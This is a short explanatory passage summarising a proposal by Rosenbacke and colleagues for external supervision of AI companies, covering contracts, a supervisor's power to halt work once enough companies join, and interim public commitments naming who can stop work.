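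Supervision would start with a contract, because companies could sign one without waiting for a law. But the contract would be weakest when it is most needed, since a company facing a very expensive stop could withdraw or move the work abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to insist on supervision, and they expect legislation to be necessary eventually. The supervisor's power to stop work would take effect only once a set number of companies had joined, to avoid penalising whoever signs first. Until then, they ask each company to publish its own line and the name of the person who can halt its work.
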